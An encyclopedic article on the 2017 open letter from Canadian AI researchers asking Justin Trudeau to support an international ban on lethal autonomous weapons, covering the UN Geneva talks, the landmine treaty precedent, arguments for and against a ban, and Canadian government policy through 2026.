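# The 2017 letter from Canadian AI researchers to Justin Trudeau urging a ban on autonomous weapons

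## Autonomous weapons diplomacy before November 2017

In *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter dated 2 November 2017, five researchers working in Canada asked Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to support an international ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own. The five were Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Rich Sutton and Doina Precup. According to Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group in Ottawa, more than 200 AI researchers in Canada signed the letter. Kerr, Bengio and colleagues (2017) wanted Canada to become "the 20th country in the world" to support a ban, and to announce its position at United Nations talks opening in Geneva eleven days later. States had by then been discussing these weapons for more than four years.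 The letter also invoked the 1997 landmine treaty, which was connected to an older dispute in the same Geneva forum.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. In a briefing for legislators, Canada's Library of Parliament quotes a US Department of Defense directive that defines one as a weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This definition excludes remotely piloted drones, because a person chooses their targets. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney who organised several of the appeals described below, illustrated the difference in The Conversation using the example of a Predator drone over Iraq. If a computer replaced the drone's human pilot, the computer could make the final decision to fire the missile.

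The American wording covers very different machines, as long as they select and engage targets without further intervention. One example is a gun on a warship that tracks incoming missiles by radar and shoots them down. The crew may have only seconds, so they switch the gun to automatic and it picks its own targets. They know what is in the water and air around them, and they can switch it off. Another example would be a small armed drone that a commander sends over a town to find and kill enemy fighters. Its software would have to work out who is a fighter, and whether that person is trying to surrender or standing next to a child, and nobody would look at the target before the drone fired. Many countries already operate defensive systems like the gun under human supervision. The prospect of weapons like the drone drove the campaign for a ban.

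Campaigners separate the two with the phrase "meaningful human control". In the letter, this means that people must determine whether a target is legitimate and make the decision to use lethal force. Project Ploughshares' *Canadians among experts calling for UN action on killer robots* (2017) uses a looser version, in which humans are always involved in critical decisions such as whether to kill. In 2017 it was unsettled how much involvement was enough. The Canadian government had asked for a clearer definition, and Walsh expected the delegates in Geneva to discuss what the phrase meant in practice.

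Whether such weapons already exist also depends on the definition. Britain's defence ministry reserves the term "fully autonomous" for machines that can understand a commander's higher-level intent, and by that definition none exist. The American definition plausibly covers at least one weapon, the Israeli-made Harpy, which circles over an area, detects enemy radars and destroys them with no human involvement after launch. The Library of Parliament lists China, Germany, India, South Korea and Turkey among the Harpy's buyers. States could therefore still agree a "pre-emptive" ban, meaning one made before a weapon is in general use, on drones that target people, but it would come rather late for drones that attack radars.

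### The Geneva forum and its consensus rule

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes it as an umbrella treaty, with the bans and restrictions set out in protocols that members can add as new weapons appear. By December 2016 it had 123 parties and five protocols, covering undetectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The laser protocol encouraged campaigners because states had agreed to it in 1995 as a pre-emptive ban.

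CCW members decide by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defined as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". One state can therefore block a proposal that all the others accept, on procedure as well as substance. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes how Russia refused to adopt the agenda of a meeting on autonomous weapons in March 2022, and delegates lost two of their five days as a result. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) says that Russia kept the word "negotiate" out of a conference's final report in November 2026.

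The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. Meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They produced no commitments, only reports that the chairs submitted on their own responsibility.

The formal stage began with the treaty's Fifth Review Conference, in Geneva on 12–16 December 2016. The conference's first decision, recorded in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), established a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the official term. Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India would chair it. The group had ten days of meetings in 2017 and then had to report to that year's meeting of the treaty's parties. Walsh noted that it could recommend steps that might contribute to a new treaty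 but could not negotiate one.

Opinions differed on the decision's significance. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, pointed out in *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016) that earlier expert groups had led to new CCW protocols, but it called the two planned weeks the bare minimum for credible progress. *CCW Review Conference*, a Just Security commentary written a week later, considered regulation still unlikely but took the decision as a sign that countries were at least willing to keep talking. The commentary's reading seems closer to the text of the decision, which specifies a topic, a chair and a timetable but does not mention a treaty.

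The conference had planned a first session for April 2017, or for August if the money was not in place by 1 March, and a second for 13–17 November. The August session fell through because a small number of states had not paid their UN contributions. The group therefore first met in November, for five days instead of the planned ten. The annual meeting of the treaty's parties followed a week later (Wareham 2018, *Report on Activities*), so a government that wanted to announce a new position that month had two occasions to do so.

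### The 19 states that wanted a ban

The figure behind "20th country" comes from a running tally by campaigners. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2017) names 19 states, with the date on which each came out for a ban:

| Year | States calling for a ban |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Pakistan |
| 2014 | Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See, Cuba |
| 2015 | Ghana, Bolivia, Zimbabwe, State of Palestine |
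| 2016 | Algeria, Costa Rica, Mexico, Chile, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Argentina, Venezuela, Guatemala |

Twelve of the 19 are Latin American. More than half joined in 2016, five of them during the December conference.

The list of countries calling for a ban included no member of NATO, the European Union or the G7, and none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It also included none of the dozen countries that SIPRI had identified as developing weapons with autonomous features, among them the United States, China, Russia, Israel, South Korea and several European states. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and a large army, was the closest to a major military power on the list. China had told the December 2016 conference that it saw a need for a new international instrument, but it had not joined the call for a ban.

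The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 81 governments that had spoken about autonomous weapons in a multilateral forum, including Canada, which first did so on 11 November 2013. Many of them had not called for a ban. A few heavily armed states opposed one outright, and the campaign (2019) later listed these as Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, Britain and the United States.

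Publicity at the time overlooked the fact that three of the 19 states that supported a ban were not parties to the CCW when it set up the expert group. Egypt had signed the treaty without ratifying it, and Ghana and Zimbabwe attended the 2016 conference only as observers. Supporters of a ban therefore made up 16 of the 123 states whose consent a new protocol would need. Adding Canada would have changed that proportion very little, but it would have been the first NATO country and the first G7 country on the list, which was a better reason to seek its support than bringing the total to 20.

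### Earlier appeals from companies and researchers

On 13 August 2014, Clearpath Robotics, a 56-person firm in Kitchener, Ontario, pledged not to make weaponised robots "that remove humans from the loop" and called for an international ban. The company built unmanned vehicles for customers including the Canadian and US defence departments. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reprinted the statement in *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) and described Clearpath as probably the first company to make one.

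Ryan Gariepy, the Clearpath co-founder who drafted the pledge, allowed that a computer might be less prone than a soldier to rash decisions under fire. He objected that computers would not, in the foreseeable future, be able to judge whether a target was legitimate or whether the force used was proportionate. Clearpath said it would continue to supply armed forces with autonomous systems, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue. The pledge was therefore narrower than the headline suggests, but also more credible, because the company had military customers to lose.

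On 28 July 2015, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires, Walsh and others released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, hosted the letter and checked the signatures. By 15 January 2016, the letter had signatures from 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people, according to an update to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). The signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

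Its argument was mostly about proliferation. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare or expensive materials, so once a major power started building them, others would follow and prices would fall. The signatories expected the weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and to reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. As researchers, they also worried that military uses would set off a public backlash against AI as a whole, and they compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which leaves room for defensive weapons such as the ship's gun.

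The next appeal came from business. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) appeared in August 2017 at the same conference series, in Melbourne, and its organisers timed it for the day the expert group had been due to meet. Its signatories were 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries, and UNSW's *Open Letter to UN* later listed 137 from 28 countries. Elon Musk got most of the headlines. Gariepy was the first to sign, and Bengio and Hinton also signed as company founders, less than three months before they wrote to Trudeau.

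The founders' text does not contain the word "ban", although news reports generally described it as a call for one. The founders asked the CCW's members to prevent an arms race, protect civilians and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The demand for a ban came from the accompanying press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017). Morris (2017) noticed the difference at the time, despite his headline, *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*. Some signatories, including Gariepy, wanted a ban and said so separately. The list is evidence that 116 founders thought the matter urgent, but not of how many would have signed the stronger demand that went to Trudeau.

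### How the Ottawa Treaty came about

In the 1990s the CCW had failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and Canada had led an effort to ban them outside it. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), by two lawyers from the Red Cross delegation to the final negotiations, gives a detailed account. The CCW's First Review Conference closed on 3 May 1996 with tighter rules on mines but no ban, although more than 40 states already wanted one. Rather than wait for the next round, the Canadian delegation announced that Canada would host a meeting of the states in favour.

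That meeting took place in Ottawa on 3–5 October 1996. At the closing session Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited all governments to return before the end of 1997 and sign a treaty. He had not warned the other governments present, and only about 50 states then supported a comprehensive ban. Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to pursue an agreement. A core group of committed governments advanced the text at expert meetings in Europe.

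Unlike the CCW, the final negotiation, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed a two-thirds majority to decide questions when consensus proved impossible. Only states that had endorsed the aim of a total ban, in a declaration at Brussels that June, could vote; others could only observe. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, which the other delegations rejected after long discussion. Under the CCW's rules, an American objection could then have blocked agreement. Representatives of 121 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa that December, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation.

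The Ottawa Treaty went ahead without the states that mattered most militarily. The United States, China and Russia, all among the largest manufacturers of mines, had still not signed by 2016, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. Maslen and Herby report that the Red Cross answered this objection by arguing that no major treaty of humanitarian law has won universal membership at the start, and that most states have still kept to the older ones. That is a fair point about norms, but it is less reassuring for autonomous weapons, because only a dozen or so countries were developing them and none of those countries had asked for a ban.

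### The researchers' standing with the government

AI researchers were unusually well placed to get the federal government's attention in 2017. That spring's budget proposed C$125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) would run. The Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) presents the strategy as economic policy, a way to make Canada "a world-leading destination for companies seeking to invest in AI". The money went to research chairs, training and three institutes: the Vector Institute in Toronto, Mila in Montreal and Amii in Edmonton.

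The letter came from researchers with close ties to the government's AI plans. Hinton was Vector's chief scientific adviser. Bengio headed Mila and co-directed a CIFAR programme, Precup worked at McGill University in the same city, and Sutton held a chair at the University of Alberta in Edmonton. The government was promoting Canada abroad as a home for AI talent, so it could not easily treat these four as outsiders. They also had reason to stay on good terms with the government, and the letter opens by thanking Trudeau for the investment.

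## What the Canadian letter asked for and how it argued

Ian Kerr, the only lawyer among the five authors, led the effort. He and the four computer scientists addressed the letter to Trudeau and copied the ministers for innovation (Navdeep Bains), foreign affairs (Chrystia Freeland), defence (Harjit Sajjan) and science (Kirsty Duncan), as well as Mona Nemer, the government's chief science adviser.

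The letter is dated Thursday 2 November 2017. The University of Ottawa (2017) announced it the following Monday, a week before the UN expert group met in Geneva. That left the government very little time to change its position on a question that concerned at least two departments.

The reported number of signatories varies by date. The Independent's *‘Killer robots’ that can decide whether people live or die* reported 216 at release. BetaKit's *Canadian AI experts urge for global ban on killer robots* reported 200 AI researchers and said that anyone could now sign. The letter's web page later listed more than 650 names. The university had invited all Canadians to join, so the later figure probably includes many people from outside the field, and 216 is the better measure of support among researchers.

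### Why a law professor led it

Kerr had campaigned on the subject for more than three years. He belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, and he wrote a newspaper column for the Canadian launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2014. According to the University of Ottawa, he and Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, lobbied diplomats at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York in October 2015.

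The letter's central phrase, "a clear moral line", came from Kerr. *Keep Killer Robots Fictional* (Kerr, 2014) had already argued that transferring life-or-death decisions to robots "crosses a fundamental moral line". Kerr also wrote an op-ed in the Globe and Mail to accompany the letter. Mines Action Canada quotes his remark there on how rarely "captains of industry, scientists and technologists" ask for limits on innovation, a sentence he had first published in the Ottawa Citizen in 2015. He also mentioned Albert Einstein's postwar campaign to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses.

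Kerr's academic work explains why he thought the problem needed lawyers as well as engineers. The law of armed conflict allows an attack only if it is necessary for a concrete military objective and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military gain. Kerr and Katie Szilagyi (2016) argued in *Asleep at the Switch*, a chapter in the collection *Robot Law*, that new technology widens what commanders regard as necessary. They called autonomous weapons a "force multiplier of military necessity". For example, if a few fighters were hiding in a crowded district and only infantry could reach them, a commander might decide that the attack was not worth the soldiers' lives. With a hundred cheap drones, the attack would become practical and then start to seem necessary. The commander would then begin to weigh the lives of civilians nearby, whom the old limits had protected.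 If Kerr and Szilagyi are right, a machine could follow the law perfectly and still leave civilians worse off, because the standard for necessity would have loosened. The letter does not include this argument, which is more original than anything in it.

### Two requests under a broader title

Kerr and colleagues asked Trudeau to have Canada announce at the November meeting that it supported the call for a ban, and commit to working with other states on "a new international agreement". The announcement would have taken one speech in Geneva, but a treaty would have taken years of diplomacy. They did not specify whether it should be a new CCW protocol or a separate agreement like the one on mines. The five also wrote that many in their field were eager to advise the government on the expert group's work.

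The letter's request covers only lethal weapons that remove meaningful human control. Some of its wording is broader. The subject line reads "An International Ban on the Weaponization of AI", and the text asks for a stand "against weaponizing AI". Taken literally, either phrase would cover any weapon that contains AI, yet the letter lists the military among the fields that AI is helping to improve. Kerr confirmed the narrow reading that month in *U of O prof, research team call for a federal ban*, an interview with his university's student newspaper, The Fulcrum. American policy at the time called for "appropriate" human judgement, which he considered a lower threshold. Washington could also change its own policy, whereas a treaty would bind it.

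A ban on these terms would leave most military AI alone. Reevely (2026), in *For Canada, the march of the killer robots is getting hard*, a long article in the Canadian business publication The Logic, gives examples of what armed forces do or could do with the technology:

- drafting orders and designing training exercises
- managing supply lines and maintenance schedules
- searching satellite images and sensor data for anything unusual
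- steering a drone along its own route to a destination that a person has chosen

Systems that recommend targets for a person to approve are harder to classify. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, told Reevely that such software can produce more targets than people have time to assess. She said that Israeli forces had gone from about 100 targets a year to 100 a day. A person still formally decides on each strike, so a ban on autonomous weapons might not apply, but an officer with a minute per target is hardly exercising the "meaningful" control that the letter refers to. The letter does not define "meaningful", and a definition would have mattered most for these systems.

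The Canadian letter is also worded more strictly than the 2015 open letter, because it drops the word "offensive". Its ban would therefore allow a warship's automatic gun only if the crew's ability to switch the gun off counts as meaningful control.

### The argument

The letter puts the moral line first and asserts it without argument. Kerr defended it at more length in *A Ban On Killer Robots Is The Ethical Choice* (Kerr, 2015), where he wanted to move the debate from efficacy to morality. He asked whether anyone may hand the decision to kill to a machine, whichever side builds it and however well it works, and he compared doing so to playing Russian roulette with other people's lives.

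That comparison fits his position less well than he seems to have thought. He told The Fulcrum that machine learning is meant to produce results beyond the original programming, so it may always produce a decision that nobody expected or can explain. The roulette argument is therefore about risk, and it would favour machines if they made fewer unexpected decisions than soldiers do. The claim that only a person may decide to kill does not depend on error rates, but it needs its own defence, and it has critics. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds that nearly every critique of these weapons rests on the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human, and he disputes that idea. He includes in it the views that a killer must be capable of suffering and sacrifice and that machines cannot obey the law because they lack understanding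 and compassion.

After its moral argument, the letter warns that autonomous weapons could become "the third revolution in warfare", a phrase from earlier open letters, where it follows gunpowder and nuclear arms. It says these weapons would allow fighting on a greater scale than ever and "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". As a result, the letter says, "machines—not people—will determine who lives and dies". The reasoning is that people would drop out of the decision because they are too slow, even if no government chose to remove them.

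Events since 2017 have made this part of the argument look stronger. Leah West, a professor of international affairs at Carleton University and a former military officer, told Reevely that full autonomy speeds up attacks, and that fighting between two fully autonomous armies would be "another level of warfare". Marijan worries about machines reacting to an enemy's machines in ways their commanders do not understand, for example during a confrontation in the South China Sea. People have averted several past disasters by overruling a computer's warning, but nobody would have time to do that at machine speed. Daniel Araya, a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, thinks autonomous weapons are inevitable because AI is too fast and too efficient for armies to keep people involved in decisions.

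The rest of the letter is about Canada. It argued that investment in AI would secure the country's reputation only if Canada also considered the legal, ethical and social implications. Kerr said in The Fulcrum that "our brand should be ethical AI," which he thought would also be good for business. But he saw that Canada's main trading partners wanted to keep their options open, so a government that took his advice might have to disagree with them in public.

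### How far the landmine precedent reaches

The letter says that supporting a ban would allow Canada to "reclaim its position of moral leadership", which it had earned with the Ottawa Treaty. It makes the appeal personal by noting that Axworthy, who launched the treaty, had first entered the cabinet under Trudeau's father.

A buried mine kills whoever steps on it, and nobody decides whether that person is a legitimate target. The letter does not mention this resemblance to autonomous weapons, but it means that states that gave up mines had already given up one weapon that acts without human judgement.

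The differences from the 1996 landmine campaign are larger. Mines had by then been killing and maiming people for decades, and campaigners could introduce diplomats to survivors. Campaigners against autonomous weapons in 2017 had to ask for a ban on behalf of future victims. West observed in 2026 that people have usually demanded an end to a new weapon after seeing its effects. She expected public pressure to bring some agreement on AI-driven strikes eventually, but thought "something catastrophic" would probably have to happen first.

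Since then there have been victims. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which AI software guided a group of drones that their operators could no longer control. The developers had trained the drones to attack fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone misjudged its flight path and exploded beside three people who were running for shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, although the civilians were not the target. But autonomous and piloted drones cause the same injuries, so someone has to establish that software was in control before the deaths can count as evidence for a ban, whereas mine injuries were recognisable without an investigation.

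Inspection is also harder than it is for mines. A government can count its mines and destroy them in front of witnesses, but autonomy lies largely in software. West noted that attack drones in Ukraine can switch to an automated mode as they approach their targets, so one aircraft can cross the letter's moral line during a single flight. An inspector who took it apart would find the same camera and processor whether or not it had that mode, and the manufacturer could add or remove the mode with an update.

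Bengio has defended the comparison with mines on different grounds. He told the Guardian in 2018 that treaties and public shaming had worked against mines even though the United States never signed, because American companies stopped making them (reported in Common Dreams, 2018). This is the best use of the precedent, since it relies on stigma and needs no inspectors. But stigma works only if the public knows which companies make the weapon, and a company that sells a drone with a pilot's console and an optional automatic mode can plausibly deny making autonomous weapons.

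### Objections to a ban and the replies

Kerr knew the problem of verification well. In his 2015 column he quoted the technology writer Evan Ackerman, who doubted that any letter or treaty could stop people from building armed autonomous robots. "We know that. But that is not the point," Kerr answered. He cited Charles Gonthier, a judge of Canada's Supreme Court, who had accepted in another case that technology was making bans harder to enforce but still thought it wrong "to simply throw up our hands". This is a good reason to have a rule, but it does not help a defence minister who cannot tell whether a rival is following it and so has a strong incentive to keep the software ready.

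The Fulcrum asked Kerr what would happen if Russia, China or the United States went ahead anyway. He replied that people commit murder every day and nobody considers the criminal code a failure. A ban sets a standard and provides a basis for sanctions. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a murderer faces police and courts, while a state that breaks a treaty may face only other states, some of which need its trade or protection. A state that complies may also lose battles. Araya's answer seems more practical. He regards the weapons as inevitable but still wants international agreements on what is acceptable, with Canada as a mediator. This suggests limits on use more than a ban on possession.

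The discussion in 2017 was mostly about great powers, but Ukraine, a smaller country defending itself, has since become one of the reported users of autonomous weapons. According to Cory Alpert's opinion article in The Straits Times, *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine reportedly used Hornet drones in June 2026 to strike targets in Mariupol on the supply routes to Crimea, without human intervention. A government that is short of soldiers and fighting an invasion is harder to shame for using such weapons.

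Critics also argued that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Ronald Bailey made this objection within days of the letter, in a column that Hot Air (2017) excerpted. He cited the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who had warned that a ban might prevent forms of automation that would make force "more precise and less harmful for civilians". Bailey's earlier Reason article, *Let Slip the Robots of War*, relied on the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks machines could behave more ethically than soldiers because fear, panic and vengeance would not overwhelm them.

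Kerr had replied to this argument in 2014. A lawful machine would have to tell combatants from civilians in combat, judge whether the harm to civilians was proportionate, and understand the operation well enough to know whether force was necessary. He thought robots would not be able to do any of this in the foreseeable future. Even if they could, he added, governments that risked fewer of their own soldiers would go to war more easily.

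West's position in 2026 lies between the two. She agrees with Bailey in principle, because a more efficient war means fewer innocent deaths, and she sees little wrong with automatic weapons where there are only military targets. But she says current systems are not ready for places full of civilians. The AI company Anthropic gave a similar reason for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying the models were "simply not reliable enough." If West is right, limiting where armies may use these weapons would prevent most of the harm and give up less of the benefit than the total ban in the letter. Such a limit would not satisfy Kerr, whose moral objection applies even where there are no civilians.

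West also thinks the existing laws of war are adequate for holding individuals to account. In her view, people who give a machine the freedom to attack are responsible for what it does, just as they are when they approve a strike on flimsy information, and not knowing how the system works is no excuse. She admitted that a US attack off Venezuela in September 2025 had shaken her faith that armed forces will obey those laws. US forces bombed an alleged smuggling boat a second time, killing the survivors of the first strike.

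Mines Action Canada had already given the expert group a more technical reply in November 2017. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it, and some governments thought this was enough. Erin Hunt, who spoke for Mines Action Canada, asked how such a review could detect bias in a system's training data, or guarantee the behaviour of a system that keeps learning afterwards. Her question is a problem for those who oppose a ban on the grounds that software is too hard to inspect, because a national review has to inspect the same software. Martin's 2026 *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons* reports that the Red Cross and a growing number of legal scholars now doubt that weapons with little or no human supervision can comply with the law in all circumstances, and want new binding rules. Kerr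 and Szilagyi's work on necessity gives another reason for doubt, because it implies that existing law permits more as the weapons improve.

Some states had also told earlier CCW meetings that a ban might damage civilian AI research. Hunt cited the Canadian and Australian letters as proof that this fear was misplaced, since the people whose work was supposedly at risk were asking for the ban. She left copies of the Canadian letter at the back of the room. The signatories were volunteers, so they cannot speak for every laboratory, and a badly drafted treaty could still restrict exports of ordinary software. The Canadian letter makes such restrictions less likely because it defines the forbidden weapon by the absence of human control and does not mention any algorithm or chip.

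### What Bengio and Hinton have said since

Kerr died in 2019. In July 2018 Bengio signed a Future of Life Institute (2018) pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. By then, more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it. The pledge covered the signatories' own conduct and did not depend on any government. Bengio hoped it would shame companies that made such weapons.

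Hinton has spoken about the subject more often, and his view has changed. In May 2023 he warned that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians, and he suggested a treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention (Fortune, 2023). That October he called on governments to commit to not building battlefield robots. In his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024, he asked governments for "urgent and forceful attention" to harmful uses of AI, including the design of new weapons (Hemmadi, 2024, *Smarter-than-human digital beings ‘no longer science fiction,’ Hinton says in Nobel speech*). At an event with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he argued that robot soldiers would make it easier for rich countries to invade small ones, because fewer of their own people would die (NextShark, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns of AI’s dangers*). Kerr had made much the same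 point in 2014.

Then, in June 2026, Hinton told NBC News that he had once believed in trying "very hard to prevent lethal autonomous weapons", but that the war in Ukraine had made the question "much more complicated" (*‘Godfather of AI’ Says War in Ukraine Changed His View*, 2026). His reason, according to TechBriefly (2026), was that "Ukraine is surviving because of drones". Many of those drones have human pilots, and the ban he asked Trudeau to support would not have affected them. His doubt matters more for the drones that finish the attack by themselves. At the event with Sanders, he had said such weapons help rich countries invade small ones, but Ukraine, the smaller country in its war, was reportedly using them to defend itself.

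## How the Canadian government responded, from 2017 to 2026

When the researchers wrote to Trudeau, the Canadian government had published one sentence of policy on autonomous weapons. Its 2017 defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, committed the armed forces to "appropriate human involvement in the use of military capabilities that can exert lethal force". Canada often repeated this position at UN talks, according to *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons* by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group. The policy did not define "appropriate", and Project Ploughshares called its meaning "anybody's guess".

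The sentence sets a weaker standard than the letter's "meaningful human control". Suppose a commander sends out an armed drone after choosing the area, the time limit and the type of vehicle it may attack. The drone finds a truck of that type and destroys it. A government could plausibly call the commander's choices appropriate human involvement. But the attack would fail the letter's test, because nobody judged whether this particular truck was a legitimate target or decided to fire at it. Project Ploughshares thought the sentence might even allow cases with no human involvement. Kerr had the same complaint about American policy.

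### No public reply to the letter

The deadline for the letter's first request was the UN expert group's meeting in November 2017, where Canada did not publicly support a ban. Project Ploughshares describes Canada as "more an observer than a participant" in the Geneva talks from 2014 until the end of 2019. When Canada did take a position, it and the Netherlands argued that existing international law was sufficient.

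The letter returned to the news in March 2018, when Canada hosted a meeting of G7 employment and innovation ministers in Montreal. The iNFOnews story *Liberals urged to tackle killer robots at G7* quoted the letter at length and reported that Trudeau's office "did not immediately respond to a request for comment". One unanswered press query is weak evidence of how the government viewed the letter. The ministers' communiqué is more informative. It promoted AI as a source of growth and, in a passage about public trust, mentioned "efforts to prevent the misuse of AI applications that could cause harm". iNFOnews reported that the meeting had largely avoided the technology's darker uses.

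Kennedy Stewart, a New Democrat MP from British Columbia, then put the matter to the government in a written question, number 1645. The House of Commons debates for 1 June 2018 print its three parts:

- when the prime minister would respond to the letter
- whether the government was working on a national policy and, if so, when it would consult Parliament
- what it was doing to keep Canadian AI out of autonomous weapons, at home and in other countries

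The government tabled its answer that day as a separate document. The debates contain only the question and the note "Return tabled", and the answer does not seem to be available online. It is therefore unknown whether the answer promised a reply, or whether the authors received one privately. Stewart's first question, asked several months after the letter, implies that Trudeau had not yet replied. In his second, Stewart describes Canadian policy as "a single sentence", referring to the one in the defence policy.

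### The 2019 instruction to seek a ban

The government changed its stated position on 13 December 2019, when Trudeau's mandate letter to his new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, asked him to "advance international efforts" towards a ban on developing or using "fully autonomous weapons systems". A mandate letter is a prime minister's published list of tasks for a minister, so a ban was now official policy. The Ploughshares Monitor's *In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy* (2020) said that Canada had until then seemed to share the view of France and the Netherlands that it was too early to discuss a ban.

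The instruction, which came after Kerr's death, was close to what the researchers had asked for two years earlier, but looser. It set no date and did not mention a treaty, and "advance international efforts" could mean anything from leading a negotiation to making a supportive speech. It also covered only "fully autonomous" weapons, a term the government could define as it liked.

There is no direct evidence that the letter led to the instruction. Project Ploughshares mentioned the letter when it welcomed the change, but only to say that the signatories could help the government at the talks. The argument for the letter's influence is circumstantial. Two of the researchers who wrote it were among the main attractions of Trudeau's AI strategy, and they had explicitly asked for a ban. The connection is harder to establish because many other people spoke to the government in the two years between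 the letter and the instruction.

Campaigners were the most persistent in pressing the government. Mines Action Canada had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, as Giuliani (2026) notes in an article for the group. Paul Hannon, the campaign's Canadian lead, used the G7 meeting in March 2018 to press for a national policy and a treaty. He told a reporter that other countries still saw Canada as "an honest broker". The Ploughshares Monitor also cited calls for a ban from thousands of high-tech workers around the world.

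The instruction's wording is slightly closer to the campaign's than to the letter's. "Fully autonomous weapons" was the campaigners' usual term, and the letter's test of meaningful human control does not appear in the instruction. This is weak evidence, because an official could have picked up either phrase anywhere. The two explanations also overlap, since Kerr had lobbied diplomats alongside the campaign's coordinator, and Hannon and the letter both invoked the landmine treaty. Sustained lobbying probably did more than the letter to keep the subject before ministers, though the letter gave the lobbyists some famous names to cite.

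### Little diplomacy after the instruction

Champagne's successor, Marc Garneau, inherited the instruction. The next minister, Mélanie Joly, appears not to have received it, according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022). The article said the omission made no difference "because the mandate was never implemented". It also said Canadian diplomats were silent at online talks in April 2022 and apparently absent for most of the discussion.

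Project Ploughshares wanted a ban and was disappointed, so its verdict on Canada's effort is not neutral. But a choice Canada made in March 2022 supports that verdict. That month, Austria, Ireland, Switzerland and 20 other countries called for limits and other regulation on certain types of weapon. Canada instead joined the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea in proposing "principles and good practices", which appeared to be voluntary. A government trying to advance a ban would have had more reason to join the countries calling for regulation.

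The Ploughshares Monitor offered two explanations. One was that Canada shares the air defence of North America with the United States through NORAD, whose American commander wanted to use new AI capabilities, and the US government preferred a flexible code of conduct to a treaty. The other was that the foreign and defence departments seemed to disagree, with the defence department more eager to keep its options open. Both explanations are plausible, but neither problem was new in 2022, so Trudeau's office presumably knew about both when it issued the instruction.

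Later accounts give Canada more credit. Craig Martin, a law professor whose 2026 policy brief urges Canada to take a firmer stand, says the country took a substantive part in the expert group and submitted working papers on algorithmic bias and on regulation based on the law of armed conflict. Canada may have become more active after 2022, or Martin may give more weight to written papers than Project Ploughshares did.

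### Canada's 2024 submission to the UN

The government gave the fullest public statement of its position in 2024, after the UN General Assembly asked states for their views. *Canada’s views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems* says that Canada is "opposed" to fully autonomous weapons because they would make it hard to trace responsibility for decisions. It also says that "it is unclear at this stage what gaps" in existing law a new treaty would fill.

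The submission's definition of "fully autonomous" reconciles these positions. According to the submission, the law of armed conflict already requires some human involvement in any weapon system, and a weapon is fully autonomous when "appropriate human involvement is absent". On this reading, every fully autonomous weapon is already illegal, so Canada could support a ban in principle and still see no need for a treaty.

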